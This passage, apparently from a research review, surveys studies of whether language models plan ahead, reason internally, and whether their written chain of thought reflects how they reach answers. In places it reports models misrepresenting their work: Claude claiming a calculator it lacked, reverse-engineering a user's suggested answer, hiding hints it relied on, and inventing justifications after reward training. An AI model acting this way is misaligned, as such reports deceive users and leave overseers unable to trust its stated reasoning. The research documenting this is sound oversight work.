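Models also prepare for text they will write later. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began that line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature there, the model wrote different words in the middle of the line to suit "habit". The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

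In 25 other poems, they added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. They found such planning features in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, the model may not plan the rhyme ahead, or the method may miss the features.

Gurnee and colleagues got a similar result with the lens. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ended a line with "the coming fight", and the lens already showed "fight" at the start of that line. When they replaced the model's internal representation of "fight" with that of "light" at every position in the text, the model wrote "morning light" instead, so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.

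*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in whole sentences. One model turns an activation into text, a second model rebuilds the activation from that text, and training rewards a close match. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, these descriptions also show Claude planning possible rhymes.

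Such a description is correlational by itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a forum post, reports retraining a natural language autoencoder on Qwen, an open model from Alibaba, and recovering 70% of the variance in Qwen's activations. In the Jacobian lens experiments, a small share of the variance accounted for most of the effect, so the missing 30% could include whatever mattered for the answer.

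### Which quantities does the problem need?

A rhyme is a single word, but solving a longer problem requires planning several steps. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one behind the Countdown experiments, looked for this kind of planning in a model whose training they controlled completely. They trained a small GPT-2-type network, with 12 layers and roughly 100 million parameters, only on artificial word problems about things like the number of backpacks in each classroom. The sentences came in random order, and many of the quantities were irrelevant to the question. To keep the arithmetic easy, numbers started again at 0 after 22, so 17 + 13 = 7.

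This model wrote out its steps, and the team studied how it chose them. Suppose X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and the problem is to find Y. The shortest solution computes X, then Y, and skips E. The model nearly always wrote the shortest solution, so some process must have separated the needed quantities from the others before the model reached them.

The model wasn't recalling whole solutions, because the test used solution patterns that were missing from the training data. The harder set of problems had at least 90 trillion patterns. The model solved about 99% of problems with solution lengths seen in training. After training on solutions of up to 21 operations, it also solved many problems that needed 28 to 32, although accuracy fell to about 80% on the hardest.

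The researchers then trained probes on the activations at the end of the question, before the first word of the solution. On ordinary test problems, these probes predicted whether a given quantity was needed with 94.7% to 99.9% accuracy. Another probe used activations from the end of the problem text, before the question appeared, to predict which quantities depended on which others. The same probes did much worse on a network with random weights, so they weren't simply computing the answers themselves.

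The probes' mistakes also matched the model's. When the team picked a new question for an existing problem, the model sometimes computed a quantity it didn't need. On the harder problems, the probe was right about 90–92% of all quantities, but it correctly labelled only 17–24% of those the model computed unnecessarily. In most of these cases, the network's activations already encoded the quantity as needed before the model began to write.

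This evidence is correlational, since Ye and colleagues didn't alter the marking for one quantity to see whether its line disappeared from the solution. An awkwardly described quantity could cause separate errors in the probe and the model. That seems a less natural explanation than mistakes in the model's plan, but the "Spanish" result shows why the missing intervention matters. Commercial models trained on web text also may not plan in the same way, and Ye and colleagues don't claim that they do.

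Depth mattered too. A 16-layer network solved problems that required more steps than a 4-layer network twice its size could handle, even though both wrote out their steps. Writing one step at a time shortens each calculation, but the model still has to work out which step comes first.

### Logic in layers

In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) intervened in four open models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. Their problems cover 11 rules of propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if". One problem states that A is true, B is false, and C means "not A or not B". The model has to say immediately whether C is true. C is true because B is false. If B were true, C would be false.

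The team ran pairs of problems that differ in one such fact. They patched activations from the original problem into the altered one and measured how far the output moved back towards the original answer. In separate runs, they replaced the activations for a whole part of the prompt with an average.

In all four models, removing the facts did the most damage in early layers, removing the logical expression did the most in middle layers, and removing the final query did the most in late layers. This order was the same when the expression came before the facts in the prompt, so it doesn't simply follow the order of the text. It also held in two-step problems, where the model has to derive one truth value before it can find another. In the middle layers, the models retrieved the values of the expression's variables from the stated facts.

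These are causal results, but true-or-false questions are poorly suited to finding intermediate steps. An intervention that changes the answer can only change it to the one alternative, so no result here is as distinctive as an unexpected "Sacramento" or 6. The team also analysed only pairs where the model got both versions right. With the facts first, these made up 76.6% of pairs for the larger Qwen3 model but 35.1% for Mistral. Guessing would get both right a quarter of the time, so lucky guesses may make up a good part of Mistral's sample. Chen and colleagues point out that how the models fail is a separate question.

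### Adding 36 and 59

A network can compute an answer in stages and still use a method that nobody would teach. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 and found two main paths:

1. One path estimates the size of the result. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92.
2. The other path works out the last digit. A feature that responds to one number ending in 6 and another ending in 9 leads to a sum ending in 5.

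The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The last digit comes from something like a memorised addition table. The estimate doesn't have to be exact, but if it were off by ten, the model would presumably answer 85 or 105, with the last digit still correct.

This counts as inference by the working standard used here, because the two partial results exist in the activations, they determine the answer, and the parts work on new combinations. It is also fair to call it a bag of heuristics, though critics of language models often use that phrase to mean that the model isn't really calculating. The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like a sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped to produce the year 1995, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9. When the researchers replaced it with the feature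 for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998, which wouldn't have happened if the citation had been memorised.

When asked how it had reached 95, Claude said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method taught in school but not the one it had used. It had learned to explain addition from text written by people, but had learned to add in a different way. A model can therefore calculate an answer and still explain it wrongly, so a textbook explanation is poor evidence that it used the textbook method.

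The mismatch can also affect the steps a model writes before its answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. Without help, it gave a number and claimed to have used a calculator, which it didn't have. The team found no sign of a calculation in the graph, but notes that the graph could have missed one.

In another version, the prompt said that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. Claude had to find a cosine and then multiply it by 5. It gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that it had got this number by dividing the user's answer, 4, by 5. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Claude changed its written working to arrive at the new one. With an easy problem, the square root of 0.64, Claude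 reached the right result whatever the user suggested.

So the model did perform a real inference about the cosine. It worked backward from the desired conclusion to the premise that would support it, but the text presented the reasoning as going from premise to conclusion.

### Questions that nobody has written down

The Dallas prompt is a poor test of whether a model can combine facts in new ways, because Dallas and Austin appear together in a great deal of text. The same problem affects most two-step questions about well-known things. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "United States" because the country often appears near her name, or because it is a good guess for any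 question about hosting the Olympics. The paper therefore excludes questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in the training data.

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni and colleagues trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts. Without writing out intermediate steps, the models failed to combine two invented facts but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. These successes can't come from memory, because nobody had written the combination down. The failures are harder to interpret, since facts learned in brief extra training may be less usable than facts that appeared in many contexts during training.

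*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) goes back to real facts but combines them in ways that are very unlikely to occur in ordinary text. One two-step question asks who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year (1900 + the atomic number of rubidium). Rubidium's atomic number is 37, so the answer is the 1937 winner, Roger Martin du Gard. A three-step question asks for the state flower of the Nth US state to join the union, where N is Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, and the 37th state was Nebraska, whose flower is the goldenrod. Always giving the most common answer would score less than 5%.

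The models had to answer immediately. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% of the two-step questions and 3.9% of the three-step questions right. The newer models did far better, especially when Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question:

| Model | Two steps | Two steps, with 1 to 300 added | Three steps | Three steps, with 1 to 300 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
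| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

On four-step questions, every model was at or near chance.

The Gemini scores are less certain because users can't switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt tried to prevent it by writing the start of each reply, and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning took place without being returned, which would make the scores too high. The unusual set-up could also have made them too low. Claude's scores don't have this problem, and they also show a rise since GPT-4, though a smaller one.

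Greenblatt also tested a January 2023 prediction by AI researcher Leo Gao that models would keep struggling to combine facts without writing out intermediate steps. Gao's easier test question was the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death (92 + 76 = 168). Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly in all 128 attempts. The harder question was which element's atomic number equals Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube (76 + 6 = 82, lead). Gemini answered correctly 80% of the time with added numbers and 20% without them, while Opus 4.5 always failed.

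These tests show that models can succeed on combinations they can hardly have memorised, which the Dallas experiment doesn't show. The tests don't examine the network's internals, so they can't identify which intermediate results it computed, but the swaps show that a concept the model hasn't written out can determine its answer. Together, the tests and the swaps are strong evidence that recent autoregressive models can infer over two or three steps in their activations, though unreliably.

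### Room to work without words

The numbers from 1 to 300 contain no information about rubidium or Pushkin, and researchers call such text filler tokens. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), the New York University paper on strings of dots, found that filler could match a readable chain of thought on certain tasks. But Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 had earlier gained nothing from filler on common benchmarks.

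Filler can help because the network computes activations at every position, even those holding a meaningless "217", and later positions can use the results. The extra positions allow more parallel work, such as looking up several facts at once or making several attempts at the same one, but they don't lengthen the chain of consecutive operations before the first token of the answer. That chain is long when counted in elementary operations (at most 21,235 in the version of Gemma 4 that Engels and colleagues analysed), but looking up a single fact may use a great many of them.

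Repeating the question several times helped about as much as filler. When these models process a word, they can use only that word and the ones before it, so a second copy of the question lets them process every word with the whole question available. Both methods might also work partly by changing how the model treats the prompt, and accuracy scores alone can't distinguish that effect from the effect of extra computation.

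In a further experiment, Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 tables with all the facts it might need, such as a list of Nobel laureates by year, so it only had to match entries from one table to the next. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered all two-step and three-step questions correctly and more than 75% of four-step questions. The network evidently has enough layers for four consecutive look-ups of this simple kind. Without the tables, longer questions seem to be so hard because the model has to recall the facts from its weights. It may recall one fact too late in the network for the remaining layers to recall the next.

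## Does an autoregressive model's written reasoning produce its answer?

Recent autoregressive models can combine two or three facts in their activations, so they may sometimes reach an answer without using the steps they write, though readers will tend to assume the answer came from those steps. A model might compute the answer first and write the steps afterwards, which is called post-hoc reasoning. It might also use the steps but leave out something else that influenced its answer. The simplest test is to check when the answer appears.

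### How early the answer appears

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared what a model has settled internally at each point in its reasoning with what a reader could tell from the text alone. They studied DeepSeek's R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, the expert-level science test, and from MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects. Both are multiple-choice tests with four options. The team tried to predict the model's eventual answer, right or wrong, from part of its reasoning in three ways:

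- An attention probe uses the activations at all the tokens so far. It learns which tokens deserve more weight, then predicts an option.
- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives only the text so far. It names the option the model seems to have chosen, or replies "N/A" if the text doesn't indicate one yet.

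On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were very accurate from the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy much later. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe had over 90% confidence in R1's eventual answer before R1 wrote anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence didn't change. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved gradually.

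Boppana and colleagues trained an identical probe on random labels to check that the original wasn't computing the answer itself, and the new probe did no better than chance. This control is weak because no probe could learn random labels in a way that carries over to new questions. Forced answering is a better check because the model itself gives the answer.

To measure the mismatch, the team plotted each method's accuracy against the position in the reasoning and compared the slopes of the curves:

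performativity = average of |slope for the probe − slope for the monitor|

Suppose the probe's accuracy rises from 85% to 100% over the whole reasoning and the monitor's from 25% to 100%. The slopes are then 0.15 and 0.75, which differ by 0.60. These are the measured values:

| | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
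| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The score of 0.417 means that the monitor's accuracy rose much faster than the probe's, because the activations already contained an answer that the text revealed only later. It doesn't mean that the probe was 42 points more accurate than the monitor. A score near zero means that both improved at about the same rate, so a probe that was 20 points ahead throughout would also score zero. The near-zero scores also come only from R1. GPT-OSS scored about half as high on GPQA Diamond as on MMLU, a much smaller contrast.

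The monitor's instructions favored "N/A" over an early guess, which delays its predictions on both tests. The difference between the tests is therefore more informative than any single value.

Boppana and colleagues also checked how much of the text R1 could have skipped. On MMLU, stopping as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence and taking its answer kept 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. On GPQA Diamond, an 80% threshold also kept 97% of the accuracy, with half the tokens. So even on the harder test, R1 often kept writing long after it had an answer.

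### Backtracking and "aha"

Kambhampati and colleagues doubted that an "aha" in R1's reasoning reflects any change inside the model. Boppana and colleagues tested this by having the monitor mark every step where a model backtracked, reconsidered or announced a realisation. They then separated out the responses in which the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout, which made up 215 of R1's 522 responses on MMLU.

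Such expressions occurred in 2.0% of steps in these confident responses and 4.5% of steps elsewhere, which suggests they are not pure decoration. For GPT-OSS the figures were 5.3% and 9.6%. According to the paper's abstract, such moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in confidence, but a ratio of about two to one is much weaker than that. Hard questions could also cause both low confidence and more hesitant writing, without one causing the other.

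A closer link would require the text and the probe to change at about the same time, as they did in some responses. On a question about the output of a line of Python 3 code, R1 at first favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2. At step 38 it wrote about the difference between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction both moved to another option. But the team found no consistent order across all the responses. R1's reconsiderations on MMLU tended to follow shifts in the probe, GPT-OSS showed some signs of the opposite order, and the results changed with the size of the time window. An "aha" is therefore some evidence that the model was uncertain, but poor evidence of when it changed its answer.

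### Before the first word

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for models' answers before the written reasoning began. They used five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, none trained to write long reasoning. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from a few premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

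The team took the activations at the colon in "Let's think step by step:", the last token before the reasoning. They subtracted the average for responses that ended in "no" from the average for those that ended in "yes", and used the resulting direction as a probe. They measured the probe's performance by AUC, the chance that it scores a random "yes" case higher than a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1.

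They also took 50 correct responses from each model on each task and replaced the reasoning, either with three dots or with a slightly altered version that implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models:

| Task | AUC of the probe | Answers changed by dots | Answers changed by misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
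| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The anachronism results show why no single test can settle whether a model uses its reasoning. The probe could predict the answer almost perfectly and removing the reasoning rarely changed it, so the models hardly needed the reasoning. But when the reasoning supported a different answer, the models usually gave that answer. They seem to have had an answer in advance that the reasoning could still change.

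Cox and colleagues conclude that on logical deduction, where written reasoning raised accuracy most, the models computed the answer while writing. The low AUC fits this, but the test with dots fits it less well. Two of the Qwen models gave the same answer in all 50 cases without any reasoning. They may have already had the answer in a form the probe couldn't read, or computed it in the few tokens after the dots. The 50 cases were also probably easier than average, because they included only questions the model had answered correctly.

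To test whether the direction has any effect, the team added it to the activations at every token after the prompt. This flipped answers more often than adding a random direction of the same size, and the difference was largest in the two biggest models. One model, steered towards "yes" on a question about sport, invented a premise to suit that answer, writing that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In another case, the model correctly wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then contradicted this by concluding that the statement "Limes is the cheapest" was implausible.

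These examples are clearer than the typical result. When Cox and colleagues had another model classify a random sample of 200 flipped responses, 108 contained both false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. Only 47 fell into the Messi category and 40 into the limes category. Many flips may therefore reflect general damage to the model's reasoning. The steering also acted on the answer tokens, so it could have pushed the model directly towards "yes" or "no". They acknowledge this and leave open whether the steering changed an earlier decision.

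The same method had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, a model trained to reason at length. The probe also performed much worse on this model, except on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suspect that such models depend more on what they write, though a different kind of steering might still work.

### Cutting and corrupting the text

Much of this work goes back to Lanham, Chen and colleagues' *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter Anthropic model eight multiple-choice tests and altered its reasoning, which was usually three to six sentences long. In one experiment, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer. In another, they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.

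In one question, 30% of a population owned a television and 24% of those owned at least four. The model had correctly multiplied the two to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, it calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%. This is good evidence that the model used the altered line, because 20% of 30% is 6%.

For each test, the team calculated how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over all the points where they intervened. A score of 0 would mean that the interventions never changed the answer. The table shows five of the eight tests:

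| Test | Effect of cutting off | Effect of a mistake | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On ARC Easy, the model would nearly always have given the same answer without finishing its explanation. On the algebra test, the complete reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time. On LogiQA, the reasoning often changed the answer but raised accuracy by only one point, so an increase in accuracy is an unreliable measure of how much a model uses its reasoning.

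Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with strings of dots. This didn't raise accuracy on any test, so extra computation alone couldn't explain why written reasoning helped this model. Rewording the reasoning made little difference, so the benefit probably didn't come from information hidden in the choice of words.

Averages like these don't show which sentences in the reasoning affect the answer. *Thought Anchors*, by Paul Bogdan and colleagues (2025), looks for those sentences by resampling, which means generating the rest of the reasoning many times from a given point and comparing the results. Boppana and colleagues cite it for identifying which steps have a causal effect on the final answer, but they warn that resampling takes a great deal of computation for the largest models and for long reasoning. This is one reason they used probes instead.

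### Ignoring a mistake or repairing it

Newer models often reach the right answer even after someone plants a mistake in their reasoning, either because they don't use the altered line or because they correct the mistake. A test that only compares final answers can't distinguish the two. Cox and colleagues point out that such a test can even penalise good behaviour. A model that can already answer an easy question should keep its right answer despite the planted mistake, but the test then counts its reasoning as unfaithful.

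In the most thorough study of such edits, *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct reasoning from nine open models and altered it at five points. Some edits were harmless, such as a correct step written by another model. Others inserted random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia, a wrong step or an invented mathematical fact. The model then continued from the altered text eight times.

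In most cases, the majority of answers were still correct on nearly every problem. Larger models recovered better, and early edits did more damage than late ones. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% even after five successive wrong steps with room to reason between them.

The text that followed the edits suggests that the models at least partly repaired the errors rather than ignoring them. One problem concerned a two-digit number with a 5 placed in front of it. When the researchers inserted a false rule about multiplying such numbers by nine, the model wrote that this wasn't quite right and returned to the wording of the problem. When they inserted a correct step instead, the same model also wrote "Wait", but then tried an example and accepted the step. A model that ignored the inserted text would not be expected to respond differently to true and false lines. Repair also took extra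 text, with seven of nine models writing 11% to 21% more after a false fact than they had originally.

But the models may have recognised the mistake because they already had the answer, or could easily find it again. The study included only problems that all the models had solved, and the original question remained in the prompt. In a further test, von Recum and colleagues let one model continue another's reasoning after an edit 30% of the way through. QwQ-32B, a strong model, recovered in 97% of cases when continuing text by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in 99% when continuing its own. The small model recovered in 67% of cases when continuing QwQ's text and in 65% when continuing its own. Recovery depended on which model finished the reasoning, and starting from the first 30% of a better model's text hardly helped.

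Forcing the model to answer immediately after the edit would help to separate the explanations. A model that ignores the mistake should be right at once, whereas one that corrects it in writing should be wrong at first and right a few sentences later. This test would not distinguish a model that ignores the mistake from one that detects and corrects it in its activations.

Of the edits Von Recum and colleagues made to models' reasoning, paraphrasing lowered accuracy most consistently. Another model rewrote the reasoning so far, keeping its content but making it sound more assured. About 8% of the sentences written after the paraphrase expressed doubt, compared with about 15% normally, and most models wrote much less. Lanham and colleagues had found no such effect in 2023, but their model wrote only about four sentences and had little room to check itself. In newer models, the style of the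 reasoning seems to influence how much checking follows, even when the content is the same.

### Directions for a different maze

If a model's reasoning helps because of what it means, then training on meaningless reasoning should remove the benefit. Kambhampati's group tested this in the maze experiment described earlier, from *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes. Each maze came with a record of the steps taken by A*, a standard search algorithm, followed by a correct route. In a second version of the data, they shuffled the records so that each maze came with the record from a different maze.

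Because A* follows exact rules, a program could check every step that the trained models wrote. The table shows results on new mazes of the same kind:

| Text before the route in training | Routes correct | Correct routes with a fully valid record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Record for the same maze | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Record for a different maze | 83.3% | 0% |

Writing a record before the route greatly improved accuracy, even when the record described the wrong maze. On a second type of maze, with open spaces and loops, training on the wrong records gave 89.1% accuracy, against 56.2% for the correct ones. The extra tokens may simply give the network more room to compute, as the numbers from 1 to 300 did for Claude and Gemini. Valmeekam and colleagues found that accuracy fell when they mixed some wrong records into the correct ones, then rose again as the share of wrong records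 grew. They infer that consistent text matters more than correct text.

The experiment is only weak evidence about models that train on relevant text, because a model trained only on records for the wrong maze wouldn't become more accurate by relying on their content. The model trained on matching records might well have used them, and 97.7% of its correct routes came after a fully valid record. Valmeekam and colleagues treat anything below 100% as a sign that the record doesn't determine the route, but the checker rejects a record of thousands of tokens for a single error.

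The link did weaken on harder mazes. In a separate experiment, the team trained the model on 50,000 mazes and tested it on mazes that required longer searches than any in training. It found a correct route for only 16% of the hardest group, and barely half of those routes followed a valid record. Reinforcement learning also weakened the link on the second type of maze. Rewarding correct routes raised accuracy from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a valid record fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The reward depended only on the route, so the training did not penalize invalid records.

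### Influences that go unmentioned

Written reasoning can contribute to an answer and still leave out an important cause of it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test for such omissions in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Lanham and colleagues, Turpin's team put biased worked examples into the prompt. The models' answers followed the bias, but their written reasoning gave other grounds and didn't mention the examples.

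In 2025, Anthropic applied the idea to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1. Its researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A, or fake data about the question that included an answer. In cases where the model used the hint, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

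In a further experiment, the researchers trained Claude with rewards for choosing wrong answers that a hint pointed to. It learned to choose them more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings it mentioned the hint in less than 2% of cases. Instead, it often made up an argument for the wrong answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku had similarly adjusted the value of a cosine to fit the result the user suggested.

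*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), the newest large follow-up, found that models acknowledged hints much more often. It gave 12 open models 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found 10,276 cases where a model switched to the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Parameter count explained little of the difference between models. R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure for it.

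This doesn't mean that R1 became more likely to disclose hints. Young's hints were more explicit, the model may have changed since Anthropic's test, and the two studies judged acknowledgment differently. The judging method made a large difference in Young's own data. One method searched the text for words such as "professor" and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of models. The other had Claude Sonnet 4 decide whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For hints that cited a professor, the first method counted 97.3% of the responses as faithful and the second counted 53.9%. Evidently, most responses mentioned the professor, but many didn't present the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

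A reader who sees only the final reply learns even less. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the replies that followed. GPT-OSS 120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its replies.

An explanation that omits a hint the model used is incomplete, but the rest of the reasoning may still have contributed to the answer. For example, a hint could make a model more likely to choose option C, and the argument it then writes could still determine its answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) therefore applies a second test to cases labelled unfaithful by a hint test. It replaces the reasoning with three dots, keeps the hint in the prompt, and counts the original reasoning as faithful if the answer changes. This is a useful correction to the hint test, but it is a weak test of faithfulness,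 because a changed answer shows only that the text had some influence. The text may still have given a misleading account of why the model chose its answer.

### Dependence and difficulty

The timing and editing experiments broadly show that models depend more on their written reasoning when a problem is hard for them. Lanham and colleagues tested this with sums of 2 to 16 numbers, where they could control the difficulty. They compared the answers that models of different sizes gave with and without written steps. The steps changed the answer less often on easier sums, and less often for larger models on the same sums. On seven of the eight multiple-choice tests, reasoning also changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than a 175-billion-parameter model's.

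Boppana and colleagues found the same pattern in the R1 family. On MMLU, the probe predicted the full R1's answers well from the start of the reasoning, but for a version with 1.5 billion parameters it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. So on the same question, one model can work out its answer in writing while another writes a post-hoc explanation. As models get better at solving problems in their activations, they may no longer need written reasoning for tests that once required it, unless the problems have too many dependent steps for one forward pass.

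A model can copy the option a hint suggests with very little computation, so a hard question doesn't force it to write down how it chose. A model that can't solve the question also has more to gain from the hint. This may explain why Anthropic found that models mentioned hints less often on harder questions, which seems to conflict with the idea that harder problems make models write down their real reasons. Anthropic notes that none of its tasks were hard enough to require written reasoning, and that a model might be less able to leave out its real reasons if they were.

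## When does a diffusion language model settle on its answer?

When an autoregressive model's reasoning appears above its answer, the model generated the reasoning first. A masked diffusion language model may have filled in the answer before any of the reasoning, even if the text has the same layout, so researchers need a log of the denoising steps to determine the order.

### Stabilisation and commitment

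For each answer, such a log shows when the leading candidate stabilised and when the sampler committed it. Kim and Choi (2026) compare these two times in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*.

Suppose the leading candidates for the answer to the apple problem are 12, 10, 12, 10, 10 and 10 in the first six steps, and the sampler commits the 10 in step 6. The answer stabilised in step 4, not step 2, because 12 took the lead again in step 3. Researchers can only work out the stabilisation time afterwards, since nobody could have known in step 4 that the 10 would stay.

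Text that the sampler adds after commitment can't have produced the answer. Text that it adds between stabilisation and commitment is harder to judge, because it didn't change the leading candidate but may have stopped another number from taking the lead.

### The correct answer at the halfway point

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a looser measure in *Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding*. They recorded the first step at which LLaDA's leading candidates matched the correct answer, even if the candidates changed later. In the example above, that would be step 2. On GSM8K, the correct answer had appeared by the halfway point in 24.2% of replies with the usual confidence-based sampler, and in 97.2% with a sampler that chose positions at random.

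The 97.2% is less impressive than it sounds, because Li and colleagues counted only replies whose final answer was correct. A random sampler has permanently filled about half of all positions by the halfway point. If the prediction for a one-token answer has been wrong until then, there is about an even chance that the wrong token is already in place, which excludes the reply from the count. The samplers also differed in that the confidence-based one completed blocks of 32 positions from left to right, whereas the random one could fill any of the 256 positions from the start.

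When the researchers placed the word "Answer:" near the end of the canvas, followed by blanks for the result, the share for the confidence-based sampler rose from 24.2% to 75.8%. The word contains no information about the solution, but it marks where the answer will go. Without it, the model has to predict the layout of the reply as well as the number, so a late match may only mean that the answer's position was still undecided.

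In one problem, a robe takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half that much white fibre. About halfway through the run, the model had already filled in "The answer is 3" but not "2 / 2 = 1", which appears in the finished reply as a step towards that answer.

Li and colleagues also tested whether the later steps were needed. Their method, Prophet, measures the gap between the scores of the two leading candidates at the answer positions. Once the gap is large enough, Prophet fills every remaining blank at once. On GSM8K, it stopped LLaDA after about 160 of 256 steps on average, and accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for the full run. This result is better evidence than the count of early matches because it includes the problems that the model got wrong.

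This doesn't mean that LLaDA needs only 160 steps to write a whole reply well. When it had to write the whole reply in only 64 steps, its accuracy fell to 58.8%. Prophet instead lets the model write slowly until the answer seems settled, so the reasoning written by then may still have helped.

Most wrong answers, by contrast, changed for the last time in the final fifth of the run, so LLaDA's predictions on these problems seem to have stayed uncertain until late. Prophet benefits from this because it rarely stops while the leading candidates are close together.

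### Reading the answer's probabilities

Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method at about the same time, in *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They call it reasoning as infilling. Before generation starts, the researchers write "The answer is" near the end of the canvas, with blanks for the reasoning before it and ten blanks for the answer after it. The network predicts every blank in every forward pass, so they can read the probabilities for the answer while the model is still writing its reasoning. They measure the remaining uncertainty with

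U = Σ H(answer token j | prompt, reasoning written so far)

where H is entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. The sum runs over the answer positions. It can overstate the uncertainty about the answer as a whole, because one token may determine the next, but it can't understate it. A low U therefore means that the model is nearly certain, and the sampler can skip the rest of the reasoning.

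With this rule, LLaDA ran 1.3 times as fast on GSM8K and its accuracy fell from 79.4% to 78.6%. Dream ran 1.1 times as fast and its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 76.7%. Horvitz and colleagues suggest that Dream may have benefited less because it began as an autoregressive model.

The model's certainty was only weakly related to whether its final answer was correct. The probability it assigned to the correct answer predicted this much better, but researchers can measure that probability only if they already know the answer. During generation, this probability predicted success better than the scores of a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to grade reasoning steps.

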